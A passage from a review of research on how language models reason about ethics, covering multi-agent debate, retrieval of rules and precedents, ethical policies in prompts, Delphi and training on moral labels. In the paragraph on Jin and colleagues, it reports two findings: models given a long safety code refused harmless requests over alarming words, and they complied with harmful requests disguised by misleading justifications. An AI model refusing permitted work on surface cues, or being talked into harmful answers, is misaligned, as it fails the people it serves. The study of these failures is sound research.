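The shift varied by model. Gemma 3's odds rose about fivefold, while GPT-4.1's rose by a factor of about 1.8, a change that was significant only in groups of three. Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person for several, which one study attributes to greater attention to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that the models' reasons differ from people's and vary by model. One of their explanations is that groups became more impartial between strangers and friends, but this conflicts with their table, where the estimates for impartiality are negative for five of the six models, three of them significantly. The evidence that groups became more willing to accept direct harm is stronger, with significant increases in five of the six models.

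A utilitarian verdict is not a mistake in itself, but the change here did not come from new facts or a different theory. The comparison was also between a single answer and a long discussion, so the shift may have come from repeated reflection rather than from the conversation. Having one copy reconsider alone for six rounds would test this.

Newer models may debate without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three members discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Each committee consisted of copies of one model, different GPT-5.6 models, or models from different companies. Members reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71 to 96 percent of replies when the instructions were friendly, and in 10 to 19 percent when the instructions were hostile. Yet in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons,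 members ended with their initial answer.

That figure includes members who probably agreed from the start, so it can't be compared with the rates at which Claude and Gemini conceded in disagreements. The questions also asked for opinions and were not moral dilemmas. Still, it shows that a transcript of a heated debate is poor evidence that anyone reconsidered.

### What is the debate for?

Debate might produce a more accurate verdict, cover the relevant considerations more fully, or leave a record that people can inspect. The evidence differs for each benefit.

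There is no good evidence yet that debate makes moral verdicts more accurate. The moral experiments described here mostly used disputed cases and measured shifts, agreement or votes. Even on questions with known answers, debate does not reliably beat one well-prompted model or a vote among several of that model's independent answers, according to research that Qian summarises. Models sometimes abandon correct answers when given invalid arguments.

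High rates of agreement do not show that debate produces better judgments. Cooper and Velásquez's system reached full agreement in 95 percent of cases in its calibration set, but a proposal written to accommodate everyone can win approval without being right. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that after a model was trained on competing arguments from assigned ethical frameworks, its verdicts became more consistent across changes in presentation but less accurate.

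There is a better case that debate brings out more considerations. The legal adviser and deontologist in ADEPT drew attention to legal risk and public trust, and in the protocol study Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's appeals to personal autonomy and boundaries after changing their verdicts. But in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the two models' reasons also grew more alike, and the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30 to 60 percent. A closing statement may therefore leave out considerations raised earlier, and anyone who wants all of them would need to read the whole transcript.

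A single model with a good prompt may find the relevant moral considerations with less computation than a debate. Zhu and Lazar found that simply asking a frontier model to list what a good analysis needs draws out most of what philosophers include. Cooper and Velásquez tested a prompt that makes one model name the people affected, trace consequences and state what it doesn't know before choosing an action. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, up to 31 percent of answers named at most one affected party, compared with fewer than 1 percent with the prompt. A useful test of debate would give several agents and a single model with such a prompt the same amount of computation, then count the considerations that only the agents find.

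The third aim, an inspectable record, has the most direct support, although the claim is modest. ADEPT saves every prompt, speech and vote. By reading these records, Zohny found that the consequentialist had given unexplained figures and the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately, problems that a bare verdict would have hidden. The records cannot show why the model produced a given vote, because an agent's stated reasons may not be what determined it. Zohny did not test whether such records help ethics committees make better decisions, but proposes expert review as a next step.

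The transcript could be more useful to the pharmacist than the vote. It would show her that two agents favored reporting her colleague the same day and that neither answered the utilitarian agent's argument against it. She could then decide for herself how much that argument matters.

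## Does retrieving norms, codes and past cases help?

The pharmacist's hospital requires staff to report any loss within 24 hours, a rule that neither self-critique nor agents sharing one model's knowledge could supply. Retrieval can supply it if someone has put it into a collection that the model searches. In experiments so far, retrieved guidance helped most with questions about what a particular culture or community expects, and much less when researchers searched a collection of rules unrelated to the test cases. Past cases also strongly influence models, partly because models follow the recorded decisions even after someone has switched them.

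### From a collection to an answer

Retrieval finds the passages closest in meaning to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. A program converts the question and each passage, such as a single rule or past case, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then ranks the passages by how similar their embeddings are to the question's.

The usual measure of similarity between a situation $s$ and a rule $r$, with embeddings $v_s$ and $v_r$, is

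$$\mathrm{sim}(s, r) = \frac{v_s \cdot v_r}{\|v_s\|\,\|v_r\|},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common.

The guidance can come from three sources:

- **General rules**, such as "ask your partner before making plans that take up their time". They cover many situations, but nobody is bound by them. Researchers also use such rules of thumb as training labels.
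- **Professional and organisational codes**, which bind the people they cover. Their drafters had to write them before the hard cases came up, so the wording is often broad.
- **Precedents**, which are past cases with the decisions people made on them. They show how someone applied a rule to particular facts, but whoever uses one must judge whether the new case is similar enough.

### Why are norms harder to find than facts?

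A search can miss the rule that governs a moral question because the two may share no important words. A question about the height of the Eiffel Tower and the page that answers it both contain the tower's name. But the pharmacist might write about a friend, his sick cousin and some missing tablets, while the clause that governs her case reads "members must disclose conduct that may compromise care". A search could easily rank a rule about visiting sick relatives above that clause.

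*MOKA* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early system for retrieving moral knowledge, found morally significant events in news articles and identified who acted, who was affected and which value was at stake. For example, a court that "invalidated" a law against same-sex marriage acted fairly toward same-sex couples, although the word sounds negative. The system used a stored set of 891 moral words and retrieved the three most similar scenarios from banks of labelled moral examples. It beat ChatGPT at labelling events, but it did not judge what anyone ought to do.

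Han, Yeom and Kim (2026), in *IREA*, applied retrieval to moral verdicts. In their method, a language model rewrites the story and each rule as a situation followed by a behavior before the search program compares them. They took the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that an action gets its meaning from its context. The pharmacist's story might become "Situation: discovering that a coworker has taken supplies for a relative in need. Behavior: hesitating to report it." The clause might become "Situation: learning that a coworker's conduct may harm clients. Behavior: disclosing it." The rewritten versions are much closer in wording than the originals. The rewriting removes details such as the cousin and the tablets, and makes explicit the conditions under which the rule applies.

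### How much did IREA help?

Han and colleagues tested IREA on 1,466 everyday dilemmas from Scruples and 1,818 stories from NormAd, where the task is to judge whether a character's behavior is socially acceptable in a given country. Each dilemma or story had one matching rule. A plain search with a standard embedding program ranked that rule in the top ten for 49 percent of the Scruples dilemmas and 71 percent of the NormAd stories. IREA raised these figures to 66 and 91 percent. The best competing method, which has a model invent a plausible rule and then searches for similar ones, reached 54 and 80 percent.

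Rewriting the stories helped more than rewriting the rules. On Scruples, rewriting only the stories put the matching rule in the top ten 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for rewriting both. Rewriting only the rules did slightly worse than plain search. On NormAd, rewriting both was clearly better.

Three models then judged the stories with the retrieved rules in their prompts. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts. The last three rows use the same Scruples stories, but the rules come from a set of 2,000 unrelated rules based on another collection of Reddit disputes.

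| Test and model | No rules | One rule from IREA | Five rules from IREA | The matching rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Scruples, Gemma 2 9B | 63.0 | 69.7 | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| Scruples, GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 71.8 | 78.0 | 86.2 |
| NormAd, Qwen2.5 7B | 78.8 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 95.3 |
| NormAd, Gemma 2 9B | 81.3 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| NormAd, GPT-4o-mini | 80.1 | 95.3 | 95.4 | 97.9 |
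| Scruples with unrelated rules, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.8 | 62.9 | 65.4 | none |
| Scruples with unrelated rules, Gemma 2 9B | 63.0 | 66.7 | 67.5 | none |
| Scruples with unrelated rules, GPT-4o-mini | 70.7 | 66.4 | 71.4 | none |

The results with unrelated rules are the best guide to what a user could expect, because a real collection will rarely contain a rule written for the user's own situation. In the main Scruples test, the collection included a rule that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for each test story, and some of these rules come close to giving the verdict. In one story, a man ends a relationship after years of his girlfriend's distrust, and the matching rule recommends ending a relationship with a partner who consistently refuses to trust you. With the unrelated rules, the two smaller models still gained 4 to 8 points, but GPT-4o-mini lost 4 points with one rule and gained less than 1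 with five. Han and colleagues conclude that IREA generalises, and it did usually beat other search methods, but retrieval itself was of little use to GPT-4o-mini.

The gains on NormAd are larger and more convincing. Larger gains make sense there, because whether guests in a certain country should refuse a second helping is partly a matter of fact, which a small model may not know. But plain search with a single rule already raised Qwen from 78.8 to 90.3 percent, so IREA's better ranking accounts for only a small part of the gain. IREA ranked the matching rule first for only 30 percent of the NormAd stories, yet verdicts based on the top rule were right 93 to 95 percent of the time. This may be because other rules in the collection often give the same guidance, or because the presence of any rule changes how the models answer. Giving the models randomly chosen rules would help separate these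 explanations, but Han and colleagues do not report such a test. They also removed the stories to which no norm applies, so the results do not show whether a model can recognise that the search has found nothing useful.

Gemma's score and F1 on Scruples with the matching rule are the same, to two decimals, as on NormAd without rules, so one pair of numbers is probably a copying error.

A retrieved rule can be on the right topic but not fit the case. In one published failure, a man secretly reads his girlfriend's messages to her ex. The search returned a rule about leaving a partner who violates your privacy, which is advice for the victim, and the model judged that the man had done nothing wrong. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that describing a norm only by a situation and a behavior may not capture conflicts between norms or which norms take priority.

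### Putting an ethical policy in the prompt

An organisation that knows its priorities can skip the search and write them into the prompt. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, proposed this as an alternative to training one set of values into every model. They define an ethical policy as an ordering of moral principles by importance, which can be more or less specific:

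- Abstract: loyalty matters more than impartiality.
- With its scope: loyalty to a friend matters more than professional impartiality.
- Tied to the case: loyalty to Aisha matters more than the norms of scientific publishing.

Aisha comes from one of their four dilemmas. She fell ill during a research project, and her friend Monica, who did most of the work, must decide whether to give Aisha first authorship. For each dilemma, the researchers wrote 18 policies, covering virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism at the three levels, with two opposite versions of each. A model had to answer that the person should act, that the person should not, or that it could not decide. The researchers put these options in all six orders, which made 432 prompts per model.

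GPT-4 gave the expected answer 93 percent of the time. GPT-3 did so 53 percent of the time, about the same as guessing between the two definite answers, and rarely changed its answer when given a policy. ChatGPT scored 68 percent, below an older model from the same family (83 percent), and the researchers suspect ChatGPT's heavier training toward particular values is the cause. GPT-4 made no mistakes with deontological policies at any level of abstraction, but its score fell to between 81 and 83 percent with the most abstract virtue and consequentialist policies.

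The expected answers were the researchers' own. Five human annotators agreed with them in only 45 to 51 of the 72 cases, so GPT-4's lead over people may mean that it interprets policies the way the researchers do. Perhaps the framework's most attractive feature is that it requires a model to answer "can't decide" when a policy leaves the matter open. The experiment did not test this, because none of the 72 expected answers was "can't decide".

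All the models had trouble with the one dilemma that set community values against individual freedom. In it, Rajesh could get a home near his work by deceiving neighbors in an Indian village about his habits, which included eating meat. Even when the policy put compassion for the neighbors' beliefs first, GPT-4 advised him to take the home, reasoning that he could go on eating meat while respecting those beliefs. A follow-up in six languages, *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, found that GPT-4 was the most consistent, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B showed significant bias in languages other than English.

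### Rules or past cases?

From the fourteenth to the seventeenth century, theologians and lawyers practised casuistry, a method of ethical reasoning that examines the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory. According to *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen et al., 2023), later scholars distrusted casuistry because a clever reasoner could manipulate it. The same worry applies to retrieval, since whoever builds the collection and the search decides which cases the model sees.

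Feng and colleagues proposed a way to build such a collection and tried parts of it on legal advice. They gathered 33 questions, many from a Reddit forum, and asked 20 legal experts in six workshops which features of a question affect how an AI system should answer it. For a question about a mobile game company that sells user data, the experts named features such as the company's location and whether children play its games. GPT-4 then wrote variations that changed one feature at a time, and members of the public were to rate possible answers to each. A collection for pharmacists could vary the amount a colleague took, whether patients got less than they needed, and whether the colleague confessed. Near-identical cases with different decisions would show which facts matter. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the cases improve a model's answers.

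In *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), people and language models predicted whether moderators of three Reddit communities would keep a comment, or how toxic members of two demographic groups would find a post. They worked from either written guidelines or up to 15 similar past decisions. When given past decisions, they first marked which ones applied, and their final answer followed from those. Past decisions beat guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for models. The difference was not significant in the fifth, the forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect this is because its moderators are lenient about unclear comments.

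In the four groups where precedents had helped, people who read the same past cases but were free to reach their own decision did no better than with guidelines. So the benefit came from following the recorded decisions. Following them helps predict what a community will do, which is what the test measured, but it would also reproduce the community's prejudices.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compared a long safety code with a few short rules plus example cases, using two Llama 3 models and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. With the long code in the prompt, all three became less helpful with harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the code made them react to alarming words, as in a question about how to "eliminate jobs at my company". The rules and cases led to less harmful answers than the code in every comparison, but they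 were also much shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Neither kind of guidance reliably prevented harmful answers. When attackers disguised harmful requests with misleading justifications, the smaller Llama complied 19 percent of the time without guidance, 62 percent with the code and 56 percent with the rules and cases.

### What do models take from a precedent?

A precedent consists of facts and a decision, and models could be responding to either. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, separated them using requests for refunds, insurance payments and similar benefits. For 65 requests on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had wavered, they wrote three near-copies whose facts supported approval ($a$) and three whose facts supported denial ($d$). They then changed the recorded decisions while keeping the request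 and the written policy the same. The effect of the recorded decisions is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{f \in \{a,d\}} \big[P(\text{approve} \mid f, \text{recorded as approved}) - P(\text{approve} \mid f, \text{recorded as denied})\big],$$

and the effect of the facts, shown without any decision, is $F = P(\text{approve} \mid a) - P(\text{approve} \mid d)$.

For DeepSeek, $L$ was 42 percentage points. In one example, a customer asked for a refund after an update removed a feature the store had advertised. He had played the game for three hours, one hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund. DeepSeek approved the refund in none of six attempts when the similar cases were shown with denials, and in all six when the same cases were shown with approvals. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the effect was 33 points overall and 27 points on requests it had decided the same way in all six attempts without precedents.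 Precedents can therefore change a model's decisions even on requests it decides consistently without them.

The facts had the opposite effect. $F$ was −26 points for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek approved less often after seeing cases that deserved approval, perhaps because the request looked weak beside them. The effect was about the same size whether human annotators thought the request deserved approval or denial, so it did not correct the model's errors. When the precedents came from a different request under the same policy, the effect of the recorded decisions fell from 43 to 9 points, while the facts still lowered approval by 22 points.

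Refunds are simpler than moral dilemmas, and DeepSeek ran without its reasoning mode. But the experiment points to a risk in giving a model past ethical decisions. A mistaken decision can do more damage when it closely matches the new case, and good search makes close matches more likely.

### When the code and the precedent disagree

Suppose the pharmacist's question about her colleague brings up two passages, both invented for this example:

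> Clause 12. A pharmacist who learns that a colleague has taken medicine without permission must inform the chief pharmacist within 24 hours.

> In Case 31, a technician took surplus antibiotics for an uninsured neighbor. A coworker found out and gave him a week to come forward, and he did. The disciplinary panel took no action against the coworker.

Through retrieval, the pharmacist learns that she has a duty to report by tomorrow, that the clause contains no exception for good motives, and that a panel once excused a week's delay.

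She and the model must still work out whether Case 31 applies. The antibiotics in that case were surplus, whereas she does not know whether any patient went without. The meaning of the panel's decision is also unclear, because a panel can decline to punish someone without approving of what they did. A model that reads "took no action" as "waiting is allowed" would make the kind of mistake that Yao and colleagues' results suggest is likely.

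If both passages apply, something has to decide between them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay comparing judges with AI models, a judge whose precedents support several outcomes equally well chooses by considerations such as justice, policy or principle. But people consult precedents to avoid arguing about those considerations afresh. A policy of the kind Rao and colleagues propose could help, but only if it ranks the right things. Ranking "professional duties over loyalty to friends" favors the clause, whereas under "patient safety over loyalty" the answer depends on what the stock records show.

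She can avoid the conflict here by talking to the colleague today and reporting by tomorrow, which obeys the clause and keeps most of what was humane about the coworker's conduct in Case 31. The conflict would be harder if the code had a clause requiring immediate dismissal for any theft. She would then have to ask whether the code itself is fair, and nothing in the code can settle that.

Before relying on a model's advice, she or the hospital could quickly test it by changing the last sentence of Case 31 so that the panel reprimands the coworker for waiting, then asking again. Some change in the advice would be reasonable, since a reprimand is relevant to how the hospital interprets its rules. But if the model first recommended waiting a week and then called any delay indefensible, without mentioning the surplus stock in either answer, it would have been copying the panel's decision without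 comparing the cases.

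## What does a model learn from labelled moral judgments?

When past decisions are in the prompt, a hospital can edit one and see whether the model's advice changes. This is much harder after developers fine-tune a model on thousands of decided cases, because the decisions are then stored only as small changes spread across its parameters. Models trained this way predict the verdicts in their own dataset well. There is less evidence that they learn why people reached those verdicts, and experiments with small models suggest that they rely heavily on how a case is worded.

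### What one training example contains

ETHICS includes training examples as well as a test. In the commonsense subset, each example is a short account with a label but no reason. An invented one would be "I took two boxes of antibiotics from the pharmacy where I work and sold them", with the label "wrong".

Social Chemistry 101, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, adds a rule of thumb. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in this format about reminding a coworker to pay for the car he crashed into. The rule is that people who crash into someone's car should pay for the repairs, the judgment is "you should", and the moral foundation is fairness. Moral foundations are the basic kinds of moral concern that one theory in psychology proposes, namely care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

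The examples in Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Stories*, are longer. Each has seven sentences, as in this shortened version of a story about a man called James:

- Norm: people should keep their pets on a leash.
- Situation: James takes his energetic border collie on long walks.
- Intention: he wants to tire her out so that she is calm at home.
- Moral action: he walks her on the leash for an hour.
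- Consequence: she flops on the floor at home, exhausted.
- Immoral action: he lets her run around off the leash.
- Consequence: she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

Both actions serve the same intention, so a model cannot use James's intention to tell them apart. The writers chose their norms from Social Chemistry 101, and the researchers kept about 12,000 of the 14,000 stories.

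Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied the judgments in all three collections. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) found that some or all of the situations in each collection came from Reddit. In the collections that reported annotator demographics, the annotators overwhelmingly identified as white and American.

### Delphi and its moral textbook

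The best-known attempt to train a model on such labels is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors could type in any action and get a short verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues reported more than four million queries in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a revised journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

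Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million judgments. About 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from a collection about offensive social media posts and 21,000 from ETHICS. The total is larger than the number of separate human decisions because the researchers made additional examples from existing judgments. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind".

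Delphi is an 11-billion-parameter model that was first trained on commonsense questions and then fine-tuned on labelled moral judgments from the Norm Bank. It judged 92.8 percent of 1,000 new Norm Bank items correctly, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3. GPT-3 reached 82.8 percent with 30 worked examples in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without any.

Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on a thousandth of the data, fewer than 2,000 examples, and the rest of the data added only about six points. Together with GPT-3's jump after 30 examples, this suggests that much of the score depends on knowing what kind of answer these annotators give, and that the models already had most of the relevant knowledge. The scoring was also coarse. Jiang and colleagues merged "good" with "up to the individual" and checked only whether answers correctly distinguished this merged category from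 "bad".

Delphi's judgments changed with context. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong. On 259 situations that the researchers wrote to test the effect of added details like these, it beat GPT-3 by 16.1 points.

### What users found

Visitors to Delphi's website quickly found absurd and offensive verdicts. Delphi called "becoming a robot" bad but "becoming a cyborg" acceptable, according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* It also called it reasonable to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, okay to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and wasteful to spend $15 billion, according to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*. Other users got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon visitors had to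 accept terms and conditions before asking anything.

These cases do not show how often Delphi failed, because people who set out to break a demo will find its worst answers. Jiang and colleagues tested it more systematically by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups to make sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of them, and with about 6 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. Some of these answers may describe the world rather than endorse it, because disagreement fell to 0.2 percent when the researchers wrote "should have the right".

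They also tried two repairs. The first was to train the model on 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about race, gender or religion, after annotators had corrected the answers. This cut the 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent. The second added ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and a program to find the verdict that conflicted least with the rules and with Delphi's answers to related questions. The combined system was 3.7 points more accurate on provocative queries and 2 points less accurate on the Norm Bank.

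### Is an average verdict a moral judgment?

Talat and colleagues argue that no gain in accuracy would fix Delphi's main problem, because fine-tuning makes the annotators' judgments as probable as possible, and a model that does this perfectly reproduces the results of a poll of the annotators. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators say that the pharmacist should report her colleague and 30 say that she should not. If the model gives "report" the probability $p$, its average loss is $-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.7$. A system that then prints its most probable answer says "report" every time, without showing that 30 annotators disagreed.

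At a famous contest, the average of many guesses came very close to the weight of an ox, which somebody could check. Talat and colleagues think it is a category error to treat morality the same way. The average moral view may simply be a common prejudice, and they give the example of discrimination against Roma people, which majorities in some parts of Europe support. Moral views have also changed through argument and dissent, as with slavery, and people can't argue with a model that outputs the current average. They add that some of Delphi's verdicts are hardly moral at all, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy.

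Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what certain people think. In the journal article, they write that they don't necessarily endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank, that these mostly represent educated white Americans, and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend learning from many people's examples partly because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values. But they accept that crowds share prejudices and, following Rawls, want general principles to correct what the model learns.

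Talat and colleagues reply to the first point that a system that prints "it's wrong" has made a moral judgment, whatever its designers intended. This seems right about the demo, and the 2021 paper encouraged that reading by talking of teaching machines a "moral sense". But the problem was partly the output format. If Delphi had printed "about 70 percent of our annotators would call this wrong", it would have been describing a survey, and users would have seen the disagreement. The objection about who took part in the survey would remain. The repairs also show how hard it is to keep the researchers' values out of the system, since someone had to assume that every group holds every right and decide which answers needed correcting.

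### What could "report him" teach?

Even if every annotator agreed, a verdict alone would leave open what the model should learn. Suppose a training example describes a pharmacist whose colleague took medicine, who promised to report losses, and whose patients may have gone short. The label is "reporting is right". At least three rules fit it:

- Report anyone who takes medicine.
- Report whatever may leave patients short.
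- Keep a promise to report losses.

They give different verdicts on other cases.

| Case | Taking rule | Patient rule | Promise rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training example | Report | Report | Report |
| The colleague took surplus medicine due for destruction, and she made no promise | Report | Don't report | Don't report |
| The same surplus medicine, but she promised to report losses | Report | Don't report | Report |
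| A faulty delivery leaves patients short, and she made no promise | Don't report | Report | Don't report |

The taking rule covers the surplus medicine too, because the colleague still took it.

A fourth rule, answering "report" whenever a text contains the words "colleague" and "took", would also fit the training example. More examples can rule it out if they include pairs of cases with the same wording except for one morally relevant fact. A stated reason, such as "because patients may have gone short", narrows the choice of rules with fewer examples, although a model may learn to produce the reason without using it.

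### Do models learn the wording?

Moral Stories gave early evidence that models do use such shortcuts. Emelin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify actions as moral or immoral. Given only the action, it was right 84 percent of the time on stories about unfamiliar norms and 79 percent of the time on stories whose actions lacked the words that best predicted the label. Adding the norm raised these figures to 92 and 88 percent, so the model did relate actions to norms. Adding the consequence raised accuracy to 99 percent, but crowdworkers had nearly always given moral actions happy outcomes and immoral actions unhappy ones, so the model only had to recognise whether the outcome was pleasant.

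Liu and colleagues offer a general explanation. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, but the moral meaning of a sentence often lies in what it implies. A sentence about kicking a child out of his birthday party and one about not telling one's mother about smoking weed share almost no words, yet annotators put both under the moral foundation of authority. A model that groups texts by similar wording has to learn each such case almost separately. Liu and colleagues call this problem the pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of meaning in context.

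Researchers trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to name the moral foundation of 7,500 situations or rules of thumb. For the rules, accuracy soon approached 100 percent on the training examples but stayed far lower on new ones. Enlarging the training set did not improve accuracy on new cases for Social Chemistry 101 and barely improved it for the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of questions and replies with moral annotations. More data kept improving accuracy on a comparison task, telling positive from negative film reviews.

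Inconsistent labels could produce the same pattern. If two annotators often choose different foundations for the same situation, a model can memorise their choices but cannot predict the next one, however well it understands the situation. People agree more easily on whether a review is positive or negative. Measuring how often a second group of annotators reproduces the labels would show how much the models could have improved.

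The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,000 examples and asked which training cases a model's answer to a new case $x'$ resembled. They scored each training case $x_t$, with judgment $y_t$, by

$$S_t = \cos(h_t, h')\,P(y_t \mid x_t),$$

where $h_t$ and $h'$ are the model's hidden states for the two cases and $P(y_t \mid x_t)$ shows how well it learned the training case. In 97 to nearly 100 percent of new cases, the model found the judgments of the higher-scoring half more probable than those of the lower-scoring half. Liu and colleagues conclude that it judges a new case by the training cases it most resembles.

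The way the score is calculated produces part of this result. A common judgment such as "it's wrong" is probable for almost any case, which raises both $S_t$ and the probability that the model gives that judgment for the new case. The share of the ten most influential training cases that have the same label as the new case is even weaker evidence. That share was only about half even in the film review task, where models are nearly always right, so a low share for moral cases proves little. The main evidence for the pragmatic dilemma is the gap between old and new cases, which is consistent with the shortcuts in Moral Stories.

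### Training the steps between case and verdict

If the difficulty lies in what a sentence implies, a model might do better if its training examples wrote the implications out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested this on the Moral Integrity Corpus, where annotators agree with a reply, disagree with it or stay neutral. Suppose the pharmacist asks what to do and the reply is "Change the stock count so that nobody notices." The steps would run roughly as follows:

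1. Action: falsifying the stock count.
2. Consequence: nobody notices when a medicine runs short.
3. Moral foundations: the action violates care and authority.
4. Attitude: the reply recommends the action.
5. Judgment: disagree.

DeepSeek's chat model wrote such steps for up to 23,500 examples, given the correct foundations and judgment for each. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on the results and compared them with models trained on judgments alone or on ordinary step-by-step explanations, which DeepSeek's model also wrote. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments on new items after training on all the examples.

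| Model | Verdicts only | Ordinary explanations | Inference steps, correct foundations supplied | Inference steps, model infers foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.9 | 64.1 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 76.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 70.4 |

The gain looks enormous in the first column because the model there scored 18 percent after 23,500 examples, when guessing among three answers would score about 33 percent. That model probably failed to learn the task at all, so its score is weak evidence about whether verdicts generalise. Ordinary explanations are the fairer comparison, and the new method gained between 4.5 and 10 points over them.

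The gains were larger for naming the moral foundation of a rule of thumb. With 5,000 examples, the smallest model reached 85 percent, compared with 57 percent for the best alternative. Oddly, it beat the much larger Mistral, which reached 67 percent, and did worse with more training data.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning steps affect the verdict. They let a model write its reasoning, replaced the moral foundations it had inferred with the correct ones, and then had it judge the case. Accuracy rose, so the verdict depended at least partly on the foundations. Accuracy was higher for care, which accounts for about 40 percent of the training cases, than for sanctity, which is rarer, so the mix of examples still shaped what the models learned.

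The experiment tested less than the word "generalization" in the paper's title suggests. The new items came from the same corpus as the training items, and the researchers reported the best of three training runs. They also used only the 26 percent of examples on which all annotators agreed, which would probably have excluded the pharmacist's dilemma.

### Who writes the reasons?

Nobody with training in ethics wrote the reasoning in these experiments. Crowdworkers wrote the rules of thumb and the stories, and DeepSeek wrote the inference steps after seeing the answer. The large models used to train a smaller one to argue from first principles also had the correct label in advance. An explanation written to fit a verdict may leave out whatever counted against it, which a model would need to see to learn how to weigh considerations.

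Among the datasets covered so far, *MoReBench* comes closest to expert-written training material, but its rubrics are for testing answers. Its experts also wrote careful essays on both sides of 30 cases. That makes about 60 essays if they wrote one per side, compared with 5,000 examples in Liu and colleagues' smallest training set.

Training on expert reasoning might not produce a better model. In Kilov and colleagues' experiment, assessors rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than laypeople's, and philosophers disagree about hard cases as much as anyone. Their disagreement could still be useful, because two good essays that reach opposite conclusions about the pharmacist would show a model which facts each side relies on and what each side has to concede. A label of 70 percent for "reporting is right" contains neither. A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model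 on the same few hundred cases, one with verdicts alone, one with explanations that a model wrote to fit the verdicts, and one with essays by ethicists, and then compare the copies on cases from a different source.

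## Can a model be trained to find and weigh several moral considerations?

A verdict such as "report him" leaves out the considerations against it, so some researchers train models to list the considerations that matter in a case. The model, a formula or a person then has to weigh them. Small models have become good at producing lists that people approve of, but there is much less evidence that any method weighs the considerations well. The best-known formula for combining ethical theories can reverse its answer when only the scale of one theory's scores changes.

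### A dataset of values, rights and duties

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 everyday situations. A value here is a good or ideal people pursue, such as honesty. A right is a claim someone has against others, and a duty is an obligation someone owes. The situations came from questions visitors typed into the Delphi demo. For each situation, GPT-4 listed about seven considerations, explained them, and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it or depending on the context.

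Three crowdworkers checked each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three rated the item as good in 91 percent of cases and accepted its label for or against the action in 87 percent. When asked to add anything missing, workers did so 0.35 percent of the time. This low rate is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because someone who has just read seven sensible considerations has little reason to think of an eighth. The published situations are also very short, such as "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", and contain little that a reader could overlook.

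Sorensen and colleagues also asked 613 Americans, recruited partly from marginalized groups, whether they agreed with the items listed for 100 situations. Agreement did not differ significantly between groups. But participants did not weight the items, and two people can agree that loyalty counts in the pharmacist's case while disagreeing about how much.

### What Kaleido does with the pharmacist's case

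The researchers then fine-tuned open models with 60 million to 11 billion parameters on ValuePrism. The resulting models, called Kaleido, do four tasks:

- **Generate:** name a value, right or duty that bears on the situation.
- **Relevance:** say whether a given item matters in this situation.
- **Valence:** say whether the item supports the action, opposes it or could do either.
- **Explain:** describe how the item bears on the action.

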